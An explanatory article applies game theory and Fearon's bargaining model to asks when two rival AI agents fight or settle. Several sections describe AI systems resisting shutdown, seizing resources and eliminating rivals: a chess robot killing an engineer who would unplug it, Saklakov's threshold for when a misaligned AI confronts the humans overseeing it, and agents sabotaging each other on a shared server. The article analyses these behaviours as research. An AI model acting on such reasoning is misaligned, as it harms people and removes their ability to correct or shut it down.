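# Conflict between two opposing AI systems: when game theory predicts mutual elimination and when it predicts a settlement

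## What counts as conflict between two AI systems?

Two AI systems are in conflict when they pursue goals that cannot both be fully achieved. An AI system, or agent, is software that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Many current agents are language models, which learned from text and can also act through software tools. How a conflict between two agents ends depends on what each expects the other to do, and game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. Economists and political scientists had used it to study strikes, price wars and nuclear weapons for decades before anyone applied it to software.

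In a simple case of conflict, two agents share a server. One has orders to install a web service written in the programming language Rust, and the other has orders to install the same service written in Go. Only one program can answer requests at the server's address, so each installation displaces the other. An agent that finds its service replaced can reinstall it, delete the other's files, lock the other's account, propose a truce, or ask a human what to do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that put three agents in much the same position. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, had already seen similar behaviour in actual use.

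Asking whether the two agents would "eliminate each other" can mean asking whether each would rather have the other gone, whether each would try to remove the other, or whether both would end up destroyed. Any of these can be true without the others. An agent may prefer a server without its rival but leave the rival alone because an attack would take hours and might fail. An agent that expects to be attacked may attack a rival it would otherwise have been content to leave alone. If both attack, one may win by locking the other's account first. Both may also stop working without either targeting the other, if their installers overwrite the same system files and the server stops.

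Elimination means permanently removing a rival's ability to act. Mutual elimination means that both systems attempt this, whether or not either succeeds. Mutual destruction means that they fight and both end up with little or nothing. A model that predicts mutual elimination does not necessarily predict mutual destruction, and opposed goals alone are not enough to establish either.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

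In game theory, a game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. The players are the parties that choose, such as the two agents on the server. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it might face. In the simplest games, each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice, so a strategy is just the choice to attack or hold back.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by one system's own goal. The Rust agent's payoff is high when the Rust program runs, and the owner's opinion of Rust affects it only if the agent's goal includes pleasing the owner. Different systems' payoffs need not share a scale, so an outcome with a payoff of 3 for each agent doesn't mean that both gained equally.

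Since fights are uncertain, players must also compare gambles. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-four chance of 80 and a three-in-four chance of nothing has an expected value of 20. A system that maximises expected value would prefer a certain 25 to that gamble, and the gamble to a certain 15.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists usually call it a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. Even two systems that attack each other are in equilibrium if neither would do better by being the only one to stop.

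### Three games of attack and restraint

Three small games cover much of what people mean when they argue about whether rational opponents fight. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives them the payoffs below. "Restraint" and "attack" replace the usual labels, "cooperate" and "defect". Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately.

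| Prisoner's Dilemma | B: restraint | B: attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: restraint | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A: attack | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets −1 for holding back and 0 for attacking. If B attacks, A gets −3 for holding back and −2 for attacking. Attacking is better by 1 in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both attack and each gets −2, although each would have gotten −1 if both had held back. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Reassurance doesn't help, because A would still do better by attacking even if it were certain that B would hold back.

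In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. The one who swerves loses face, but a collision is far worse for both.

| Chicken | B: restraint | B: attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: restraint | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A: attack | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A now does better to hold back if B is sure to attack, since −1 is better than −10, and to attack if B is sure to hold back. This gives two equilibria in which one side attacks and the other holds back, but the table doesn't determine which side attacks. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. Let q be the probability that B attacks. A's expected payoff is −q if it holds back and 1 − 11q if it attacks, and these are equal when q is 0.1. In that equilibrium each side attacks one time in ten, and both attack one time in a hundred.

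That small number holds only if each side correctly estimates the other's chance of attacking. Two systems that each put the other's chance of attacking at 5 per cent will both attack, and both will get −10. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) gives a similar example from history. In the 1750s the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to stake out their claims. Their forces clashed and neither side found it possible to back down, though according to one historian neither government had wanted to fight.

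The Stag Hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can desert the other to catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | B: restraint | B: attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A: attack | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, attacking a peaceful rival gives a player 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival attacks, restraint gives 0 and attacking gives 1. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual restraint. If A believes that B will attack with probability q, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 3 − 3q and attack gives 2 − q. A therefore does better by attacking once q exceeds one half, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

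The games differ in how much a side gains by attacking. Clifton, following earlier work in sociology, calls the gain from attacking a peaceful rival "greed" and the gain from meeting an attack with an attack "fear". Both are differences between payoffs and imply no emotion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, greed and fear are both 1. In Chicken, greed is 1 and fear is −9, so a side that expects an attack has a strong reason to hold back. In the Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so a side has reason to attack only if it expects to be attacked.

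An observer who sees two AI systems attacking each other cannot tell from the attacks alone which game they are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each is doing the best it can, given its payoffs. In a Stag Hunt, they may be fighting because neither trusts the other, and credible evidence of peaceful intentions would let them stop. In Chicken, at least one has misjudged the other, unless both knowingly risked a fight. A remedy for one game can do harm in another. A show of readiness to fight may make a rival back down in Chicken, but in a Stag Hunt it gives the rival a reason to attack.

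### Fights that both sides would rather have skipped

None of the three games is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The players have nothing to negotiate about, because each would refuse any change that the other wanted.

A contest can have incompatible goals without being zero-sum, as with the two agents on the server, which cannot both have their program at the same address. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated pure opposition of interests as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination and otherwise not even in war. He took winning to mean doing well by one's own values, which a side can do by making a deal or by avoiding damage that would hurt both. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament, told him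 he had not understood until he read Schelling's work that a single contest could contain both conflict and common interest.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the same judgement about software, that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions the agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. A numerical example shows why this is true of fights. Systems A and B contest a block of computing capacity worth 100, which they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the winner permanently takes all the capacity. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins, through processor time, lost work and damage. Both systems know all these numbers. A system's payoff is the capacity it ends up with minus its losses from fighting, and harm to the other system adds nothing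 to it.

Suppose A and B fight and A wins. A ends up with 90 and B with −10, for a total of 80. If B had handed everything over at the start, A would have had 100 and B nothing, so each would have been better off by 10. The same is true in reverse if B wins. Whoever wins, both sides would have preferred the same result without the fight. The contest is not zero-sum, because the payoffs total 100 without a fight and 80 with one, and in a zero-sum contest the total could not change. No fight that uses up something both sides value is zero-sum, however bitterly they disagree about who should get what is left.

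A costly conflict is a fight to which every side would have preferred some other available outcome. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton uses nearly this definition for conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's. He applies it after the fact, asking whether all parties prefer some alternative to what actually happened. Hammond and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts any outcome as conflict if every side would have preferred an available alternative. Under their definition, two fishing fleets that empty a shared lake are in conflict even if neither touches the other's boats.

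The definition identifies a fight as wasteful but does not explain how to avoid it. B has no reason to hand over everything at the start when it might win, and finding the bargaining range, the set of divisions both sides would accept in advance, takes a further calculation. But if both sides can see that fighting destroys 20 units in total and they fight anyway, some obstacle must be keeping them from a better arrangement.

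Some fights fall outside the definition. Clifton's clearest case is pure spite, where a system behaves as though its goal were to make its rival's payoff as low as possible, so no outcome could please both. Relative scoring is a less exotic case with the same result. Suppose A and B each care only about the difference between what they end up with. If both lose 10 by fighting, B's loss pleases A exactly as much as A's own loss hurts it, and the contest is zero-sum. Weaker versions matter too. If A counts each unit that B loses as half a unit gained, a fight in which both lose 10 is equivalent, for A, to losing 5. Clifton thinks the extreme cases are unlikely and treats them as the end of a spectrum along which a system counts fighting as less and less of a loss.

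An AI system's payoff counts only the losses that matter to its own goal. If two agents delete each other's files and the server's owner loses a day's business, that loss appears in neither agent's payoff unless its goal includes it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* therefore separates conflict that is costly for people from conflict that is costly for the systems themselves. The two usually occur together, because wars destroy things that are useful for almost any goal, but one could occur without the other.

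### What "rational" means in these models

In these models, a rational player chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. Schelling described this assumption as a conscious calculation of advantages based on an explicit and consistent set of values. The definition doesn't specify what the values are, so a rational system's goal may be to cure a disease, win a lawsuit or fill a disk with zeros.

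Rationality therefore implies neither good will nor malice. Players with any goals can face a Prisoner's Dilemma, although it is often taught as a parable about selfishness. Suppose one agent's task is to shorten a hospital's waiting times and another's is to cut its energy bill. Neither agent has a selfish goal. If their payoffs have the order shown in the first table, each will undo the other's work, and waiting times and energy use will both be worse than if they had left each other alone. Similarly, a system that is indifferent to its rival's survival will leave the rival running when an attack would hinder its own goals more than help them.

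The definition also does not require the beliefs to be true, and players who meet it may not be in equilibrium. Clifton points out that two players can each make the best choice given what they expect of the other and still collide, as in Chicken when each thinks the other will probably swerve.

Real AI systems may not fit the definition well. Schelling adopted it because it made theory possible, and he warned that the results might be either a good approximation of actual behaviour or a caricature of it. Clifton similarly warns in his research agenda that training may produce an AI system that follows a messy collection of rules of thumb, which no single set of payoffs captures. The rational solution of a game would be a poor forecast of what such a system will do, though it would still be a benchmark for measuring the system's behaviour.

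## Does having a goal give a system reason to eliminate its rival?

The usual argument that AI systems would eliminate each other starts from the premise that nearly any goal is easier to achieve if a system has more resources and survives longer. A rival with a different goal uses resources that the system could use itself, and may one day interfere with its work. Eliminating the rival would free those resources and prevent any interference. The rival can reason the same way, so each side attacks.

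The premises about resources and survival come from work on the danger that AI poses to people. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Its example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) works through this example in detail. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that maximises its expected wins will try to keep its power on. If it believes that one engineer will keep trying to unplug it, its best plan may be to kill him, because its payoff counts only chess wins. Computing power and money would also help the robot win, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks.

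The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate goals make a wide range of final goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system".

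Neither writer concludes from this that two such systems would fight. Omohundro lists trade first among the ways a system might get resources from others, before manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Bostrom's main example of unlimited expansion is a "singleton", a system so far ahead that it faces no serious rival. He adds that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that the possible presence of other powerful systems complicates their reasons for expanding in ways nobody yet fully understands.

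In the talk *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that systems in conflict would each make their own structure so complex that competitors would waste resources trying to sense and model it. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste would give all sides an incentive to coexist. He suggested that some weaker systems could survive alongside stronger ones, because setting a hard puzzle seems to be easier than solving one. This is more a conjecture than a result, and a stronger system might be able to cut the power to a weaker one that it could not model.

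A program can also make itself harder to eliminate by copying itself. Omohundro expects systems to spread their copies over different places so that losing one matters less. If system A deletes system B from a shared server while a copy of B runs elsewhere, A gains the server but has not eliminated B. The premise that having a goal gives a system reason to survive therefore gives A a reason to remove B, but it also gives B a reason to make itself hard to remove.

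### How widely do the premises hold?

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the survival premise a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, models in which a system moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. As Saklakov (2026) summarises their result in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, most reward functions in a broad class of these models make it optimal to avoid states that cut off future options, such as shutdown. Intuitively, if a system can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and someone assigns the rewards at random, shutdown will be the best state only one time in ten.

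The theorem is not enough to show that a system has reason to eliminate its rival. It applies to Markov decision processes, which have a single decision-maker in surroundings that follow fixed probabilities, so there is no rival that plans a response. A system could also avoid shutdown without attacking whoever might shut it down, for example by hiding, making backups or becoming useful to the other side.

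The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the premises hold as widely as Bostrom thought. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but not that it would be more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. One could reply that resources and survival matter because they improve an agent's later choices, so a model of a single choice cannot measure their value. The bias against chance could favour either fighting a rival or leaving it in place, because the outcome of a fight is uncertain and so is the future behaviour of an unpredictable rival.

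This dispute matters a great deal for predicting what an AI system with an unknown goal will do. It matters less in the running example, where A and B both want the same computing capacity, so the resource premise is true by assumption. We still need to test the step from wanting a rival gone to attacking it.

### What a fight is worth

If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, the expected value of fighting is 60 − 10 = 50 for A and 40 − 10 = 30 for B.

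Suppose A holds 40, B holds 60, and A expects this division to last if it does nothing. Attacking would raise A's expected payoff from 40 to 50. If A held 55 instead, attacking would lower it from 55 to 50, so A has reason to attack only in the first case. Yet A would be better off in both cases if B vanished without A having to attack, so the premises of the elimination argument are equally true in both. The argument misses the difference because it includes what A would gain from B's absence but not what A would lose or risk by eliminating B.

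The argument's conclusion that each side attacks fails in both cases. B holds 60 in one and 45 in the other, and fighting is worth only 30 to it, so B prefers to leave A alone. No other division of the capacity would make both sides prefer a fight. A gains by fighting only if it holds less than 50, and B only if it holds less than 30, but their holdings add up to 100. Changing the odds would not make both prefer a fight either, because the values of fighting to the two sides always add up to 100 minus both sides' losses, so they cannot both exceed what each side already holds.

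This reasoning assumes that A and B agree about the odds and that each expects the other not to attack. If either has hidden information or fears being attacked first, mutual attack becomes possible again. The reasoning also treats the present division of capacity as fixed, although B might hand some over when A holds only 40.

The picture changes as A's victory becomes more certain and cheaper:

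| A's chance of winning | Loss to each side | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 89 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 0 |

In the last row, A gains by attacking whenever B holds more than 2. If A were certain to win and lost nothing by fighting, it would attack for any amount. The elimination argument is strongest here, but it predicts a one-sided attack, because B has nothing to gain by starting a fight and would fight only to defend itself.

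These figures also assume that each extra unit of capacity is worth as much to A as the one before. Suppose instead that A's task needs only 50 units and any more are useless to it. Fighting at the original odds is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20, so A holds back even if it has only 40 units. Bostrom argues that modest goals do not necessarily make a system safe, because a system told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made exactly 32. But his argument assumes that acquiring the extra resources has no relevant downside, which is not true of a war against a capable rival.

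The remaining premise is that B may interfere later. Suppose A holds 55, and there is a 20 per cent chance that B will one day disable A and take everything. Peace is then worth 0.8 × 55 = 44 to A, so attacking, which is worth 50, looks better. Any risk above one in eleven is enough to make it so. But A could also reduce the risk without eliminating B. Omohundro expects systems to harden themselves physically, store their data redundantly and guard against intrusion. If such defences used up 4 of A's 55 and removed the danger, A would keep 51, which is more than it would get by attacking.

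### The confrontation threshold

Saklakov works out when a system should accept a one-time loss to end a continuing danger. His model has an AI system and human authorities who can shut it down. The system receives a reward of 1 at each step while it runs. At each step, the humans have a fixed chance s of shutting it down permanently, after which it receives nothing. The system can also "confront" them, which reduces its reward by C, uses up one step and removes the danger of shutdown forever.

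Whether a goal gives a system reason to eliminate its rival depends on how much the system values later rewards. Let d be its discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts d times as much as a reward now. Cooperating forever is worth 1 / (1 − d(1 − s)), and confronting at once is worth d / (1 − d) − C. The system gains by confronting when C is below the confrontation threshold, which is d / (1 − d) minus the value of cooperating.

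With d = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per step, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and confrontation 99 − C, so the system would confront the humans if C were below about 48.75 steps' worth of reward. This threshold is high despite the small risk per step because the system values rewards so far ahead that, if it cooperated, it would probably be shut down before collecting them. With d = 0.9 and a risk of 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about 3.74. With d = 0.5 and a risk of 50 per cent, it is negative, so the system would not confront the humans even if C were zero, because the step of reward it lost by doing so would matter more to it than the future it secured.

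Drawing on Turner and colleagues, Saklakov also makes the broader claim that almost any misaligned system will confront the humans sooner or later. By "misaligned" he means that the system's payoff includes no penalty for harming people or taking away their control. The claim is too strong by his own threshold, because the system with d = 0.9 does better to live with the 10 per cent risk if confrontation lowers its payoff by 5. The claim also relies on the assumption that confrontation is the only sure way to avoid shutdown.

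This result depends mostly on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose that it succeeds with probability 0.6 and reduces the payoff by 10, as in the running example, and that failure means immediate shutdown. For the system with d = 0.99, confrontation is then worth 0.6 × 99 − 10 = 49.4, slightly less than the 50.25 from cooperating. If success were certain, confrontation would be worth 89.

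Saklakov then lets the humans choose between trusting the system and shutting it down pre-emptively, with both sides knowing each other's incentives. Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if the system would lose by confronting the humans, but not if it would gain, because it would then turn on humans who trusted it, and they know this. He says restraint also cannot be an equilibrium if the system would neither gain nor lose. Under the usual definition, however, it still is one, though fragile, because neither side could do better by switching alone.

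Some of this carries over to two AI systems. A can make the same comparison with B in the humans' place, where s is the chance per step that B disables A. A patient A will again give up a lot to remove a small but permanent risk. But the assumption that an attack is certain to succeed cannot hold for both systems, because if they attack each other, at most one can win. The risk is also not fixed, because B's decision whether to attack depends on what it expects A to do.

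Saklakov's remedy for conflict with humans doesn't transfer easily to conflict between AI systems either. He proposes building the system so that it would lose more by harming people than it could gain. That penalty protects B only if it also covers harm to other AI systems. Saklakov notes that two aligned systems might still fight over resources or because their goals differ slightly. He offers no theorem about several AI systems, but he conjectures that a single one with something to gain from seizing power could draw the others into conflict.

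### When a rival is worth more alive

B is a competitor and a threat to A, but it may also do work that A would otherwise have to do itself. By the economic principle of comparative advantage, A can gain from trading with B even if B is worse at every task, because each routine job B takes on frees some of A's limited capacity for the work where A's lead is greatest.

Suppose the full 100 units of capacity would be worth only 80 to A without B's work. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 80 − 10 = 38 to A. If A already holds 40, it now does better to leave B alone, although it gained by attacking when B was merely in the way.

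Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that this protection lasts only as long as the stronger side needs what the weaker side provides. In his model, humanity and a population of AI systems bargain over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people will accept a division that leaves them at least as well off as they were before AI only if the share they need is smaller than the sum of two fractions of the AI's output. The first is the fraction it would lose without human help, and the second is the loss that people could inflict on it if bargaining failed. If people need 30 per cent of the resources, but human help accounts for 20 per cent of the AI's output and they could inflict a loss of 5 per cent, the AI will not agree to that share, because the two fractions add up to only 25 per cent.

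Comparative advantage shows only that the first fraction is greater than zero. That is not enough to protect the weaker side if the stronger side loses more by keeping it than it gains. Mohseni's example is that most of the horse and mule population in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals. The second fraction shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than people's ability to do damage. For example, a loss of 10 is a tenth of an output of 100 but a hundredth of an output of 1,000.

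Mohseni's model shows how a weaker party loses its leverage, but that falls short of showing that the stronger party will destroy it. In the model, a peaceful agreement can still leave people worse off than before. Mohseni also accepts that people would be no worse off if an AI could get everything it wants without touching what they have. He assumes, without deriving it, that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI systems may continue to depend on people.

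The argument applies most strongly to AI systems of unequal strength. Rivals of similar strength can still do each other serious damage, so each keeps some leverage even if they have nothing to trade. But trade may protect an AI system less than it protects people. Mohseni shows that when several identical suppliers offer the same input, each gets only what it would have had if bargaining failed. Because software is easy to copy, A may be able to replace B's work by running more copies of itself on B's capacity.

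In the last row of the table, A wins with probability 0.99 and each side loses 1 by fighting. If capacity is worth a fifth less to A without B's work, fighting is worth 78.2 to A, and A has no reason to attack as long as B holds no more than about 22. Once A can do that work itself, the value of fighting returns to 98, and B is safe only if it holds 2 or less.

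## If fighting destroys value, why not strike a deal?

When A held 40 units of capacity and B held 60, A had reason to attack. B could have removed that reason by handing over slightly more than 10 units. It would have kept almost 50, while a fight was worth only 30 to it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to make deals like this. He argued that an explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from settling. Many scholars had thought it enough to show that both governments saw war as a gamble worth taking, but a gamble can be better than the status quo and still be worse than a settlement.

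### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins it otherwise. Whoever wins, A loses a and B loses b from the fighting, so the expected value of fighting is p − a for A and 1 − p − b for B.

Let x be A's share in a deal, which leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the deal to fighting if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − a and p + b to a fight. This is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, so it exists whenever fighting destroys any value. In the running example, p is 0.6 and a and b are both 0.1, so the range runs from 50 to 70 units for A.

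Fearon measures the costs relative to what the prize is worth. If the capacity were worth 1,000 to each system and a fight still cost each of them 10, the range would run from 590 to 610, only 2 per cent of the prize. Systems that value the prize highly have less room for a deal, though some room always remains.

Which deal the two sides make within the range depends on who can make a final, take-it-or-leave-it offer. If B can, B offers A 50 and keeps 50. If A can, A keeps 70 and offers B 30. In both cases, the side making the offer gets all 20 units that they save by not fighting.

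Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out the strange consequence that a threatened side that knows the odds always does better to concede than to fight, however much it has to give up. If A held only 5 units, B would hand over another 45. Powell doubts that this fits the run-up to the Second World War, when the British government became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to give it to him. He concludes that ignorance of the other side's demands cannot be the only thing that prevents settlements.

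### What the range depends on

To strike a deal, both sides need to know the odds and the costs of a fight. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.65, each expects 55 from a fight after costs, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Fearon notes that at most one of two such estimates can be right, so rational rivals should realise that an acceptable deal exists even when they can't tell what it is. Finding it is harder if each side gains by exaggerating its strength.

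The model also assumes that neither side likes risk. A dislike of risk only makes a deal easier. If A has no use for more than 50 units, fighting is worth 20 to it, and the range of acceptable deals widens to between 20 and 70 units for A. A taste for risk can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose each system has a job that gains from scale, so that its payoff rises with the square of its share. All the capacity is worth 100, but half of it is worth only 25. Fighting is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B. To do as well from a deal, A would need about 71 units and B about 55, which add up to more than the 100 available. Fearon compared a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and thought few had existed. An AI system could have them for an ordinary technical reason, such as a job that runs badly on half the hardware.

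Finally, the deal has to hold. In the simplest case, it needs no court or police to enforce it. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the sides divide the prize in proportion to their strength, here 60 to 40, each will keep preferring its share to a fight. That stops being true if striking first improves the odds, or if one side expects to grow stronger.

Keeping the peace may also be expensive. Powell notes that many models leave out the cost of the forces that deter an attack. If A and B each had to spend 12 on defences for as long as they both survived, a deal would leave them 76 to share, while their expected payoffs from fighting add up to 80. At least one of them would then prefer to fight, because victory would remove the need for defences. This is one of the better explanations of why rational systems might try to eliminate each other. Both would do even better if they dropped their defences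 together, but each would have to trust the other to do so.

### Prizes that cannot be split

The two agents on the shared server want the same address, which they can't usefully split. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle make war rational, but he doubted that many prizes are truly indivisible. One side can compensate the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could have alternated, but Fearon thinks the conventions of the time made that unworkable. Software agents may have fewer such conventions. The Rust and Go agents could alternate by the day, or one could give up the address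 in exchange for memory.

Powell went further and argued that indivisibility never removes the bargaining range. A fight over an indivisible prize is a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A lottery with the same odds but no fighting is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, instead of 50 and 30. This also works for the two systems whose jobs gain from scale, because a lottery, like a fight, gives each of them either everything or nothing.

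The loser of the draw still has reason to attack. If B loses, it holds nothing, while a fight is worth 30 to it. If A loses, a fight is worth 50 to it. Both would accept defeat in the draw only if fighting cost B more than 40 and A more than 60. Splitting a divisible prize 60 to 40 avoids this problem because neither side ends up with nothing. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He therefore classes indivisible prizes, along with a taste for risk, as commitment problems.

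### When a deal is little better than defeat

A weak side may prefer almost any deal to fighting. The bargaining range shifts in the stronger side's favour as its chance of winning rises, and it narrows as fighting destroys less value.

| A's chance of winning | Loss to each side | A's share in a deal | B's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 50 to 70 | 30 to 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 80 to 100 | 0 to 20 |
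| 0.9 | 1 | 89 to 91 | 9 to 11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 to 100 | 0 to 2 |

In the last row, B gets nothing if A makes the final offer. This is a peaceful settlement in the model, but a program with no computing capacity cannot run, so B is gone, or at least inactive for as long as A keeps the capacity. Evidence that two rational systems would avoid a war therefore does not show that both would survive.

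Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses Fearon's model to study conflict between people and AI, but only AI systems roughly as powerful as humans. He argues that as the power gap grows, the stronger side loses less by fighting, until strategic models no longer apply. He compares this to people stepping on ant-hills.

### Six explanations for a costly fight

If A and B fight although a better deal exists, some assumption behind the range must have failed. Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni tried to list every way this can happen to rational agents in their 2022 series for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They extended Fearon's explanations to six:

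| Cause | What goes wrong | Example with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | One side misjudges the other, which cannot or will not reveal the truth | A demands 75 because it underestimates B |
| Inability to commit | Both want a deal, but one would later gain by breaking it | B would attack once it had grown stronger |
| Indivisibility without a lottery | The sides can neither split the prize nor draw lots for it | Both need the same server address |
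| A bad equilibrium | Each rightly expects an attack, though mutual restraint would also be an equilibrium | Both attack in the Stag Hunt |
| Miscoordination | Each acts on a reasonable but mistaken guess about the other | A insists on 65 and B on 45 |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | One side expects its rival to punish any conditional offer of peace | B attacks without offering a truce |

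The argument that this list is complete starts with games in which the players have no private information. Clifton cites a theorem by Kalai and colleagues about players who can make conditional commitments ("I will hold back if you do") and can draw lots together. In equilibrium, such players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would be better for everyone. So if every equilibrium includes a wasteful fight, the players must lack either the ability to make these commitments or a way to draw lots together. Private information is another possible cause if the players can't or won't disclose it.

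The players may also fail to reach a peaceful equilibrium that exists. They may end up in a worse equilibrium, or in none at all, since rational players can be wrong about each other's plans. If they end up in none, either both sides aimed for an efficient outcome but chose incompatible strategies, or at least one side chose a strategy that could never lead to an efficient outcome. Clifton can think of only one reason a rational agent would choose such a strategy when conditional commitments are available, the fear of punishment in the last row, and he considers it implausible.

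The argument is informal, but its outline is sound. Two players are either in equilibrium or not, and if they are, a better equilibrium either exists or does not. Its weakness is that the causes overlap. Clifton treats a lottery over a holy site as a commitment problem in the main text but lists indivisibility separately in the appendix. In a footnote, he claims that rational agents who fight over an indivisible prize are not in an inefficient conflict. That is hard to reconcile with his definition, because both sides would have been better off if the eventual loser had given up the prize at the start. A complete list of causes also doesn't show how common each one is.

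Miscoordination is the main addition to Fearon's account. Clifton notes that Fearon assumed the sides would find an efficient equilibrium if one existed. Powell was also reluctant to blame wars on bad equilibria without a theory of why players would end up in them. Leaving out miscoordination is easier to defend for governments with centuries of shared diplomatic practice than for two AI systems that have never interacted.

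Even agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers deliberately created the mismatch and used a model that is now old. They expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but warn that better capabilities may worsen conflict between agents with different goals.

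### Is each system a single actor?

The analysis so far treats A and B as two actors, each with one set of payoffs. Fearon made the same simplification about states. He conceded in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, and he set aside leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer its harms. Goldstein thinks the simplification does little harm. He applies one analysis to a lone superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents and a government of different AIs, because he thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players.

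Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, give a reason why a deal may not be possible. In their model, two countries know the odds of winning, can pay each other and can sign enforceable treaties. Some payment always prevents war if each leader's share of the gains from war equals that leader's share of the losses, but there may be no such payment if the leaders' share of the gains is larger.

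The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose they hold 50 units each, and each system's decision-making component counts every unit gained twice and every unit lost once. Compared with leaving things as they are, a fight is worth 60 − 20 − 10 = 30 to A's component and 40 − 30 − 10 = 0 to B's. A's component would hold back only if it received at least 15 units, which it counts as 30. B's would give up none, because it counts a fight as no worse than leaving things as they are.

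Powell's lottery would help here too. Without the losses from fighting, the same gamble is worth 40 to A's component and 10 to B's, so both would prefer a binding lottery to a fight. But if the components bore none of the losses, they would have no reason to prefer the lottery, even though fighting would leave both systems worse off. An AI system could have this flaw if its owner scored the agent in charge on the capacity it captured and counted the damage against other agents.

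Owners may even want a biased agent. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader, because a leader who is readier to fight can extract more from the other side. War can follow if the countries choose their leaders before they know how strong their rival will be.

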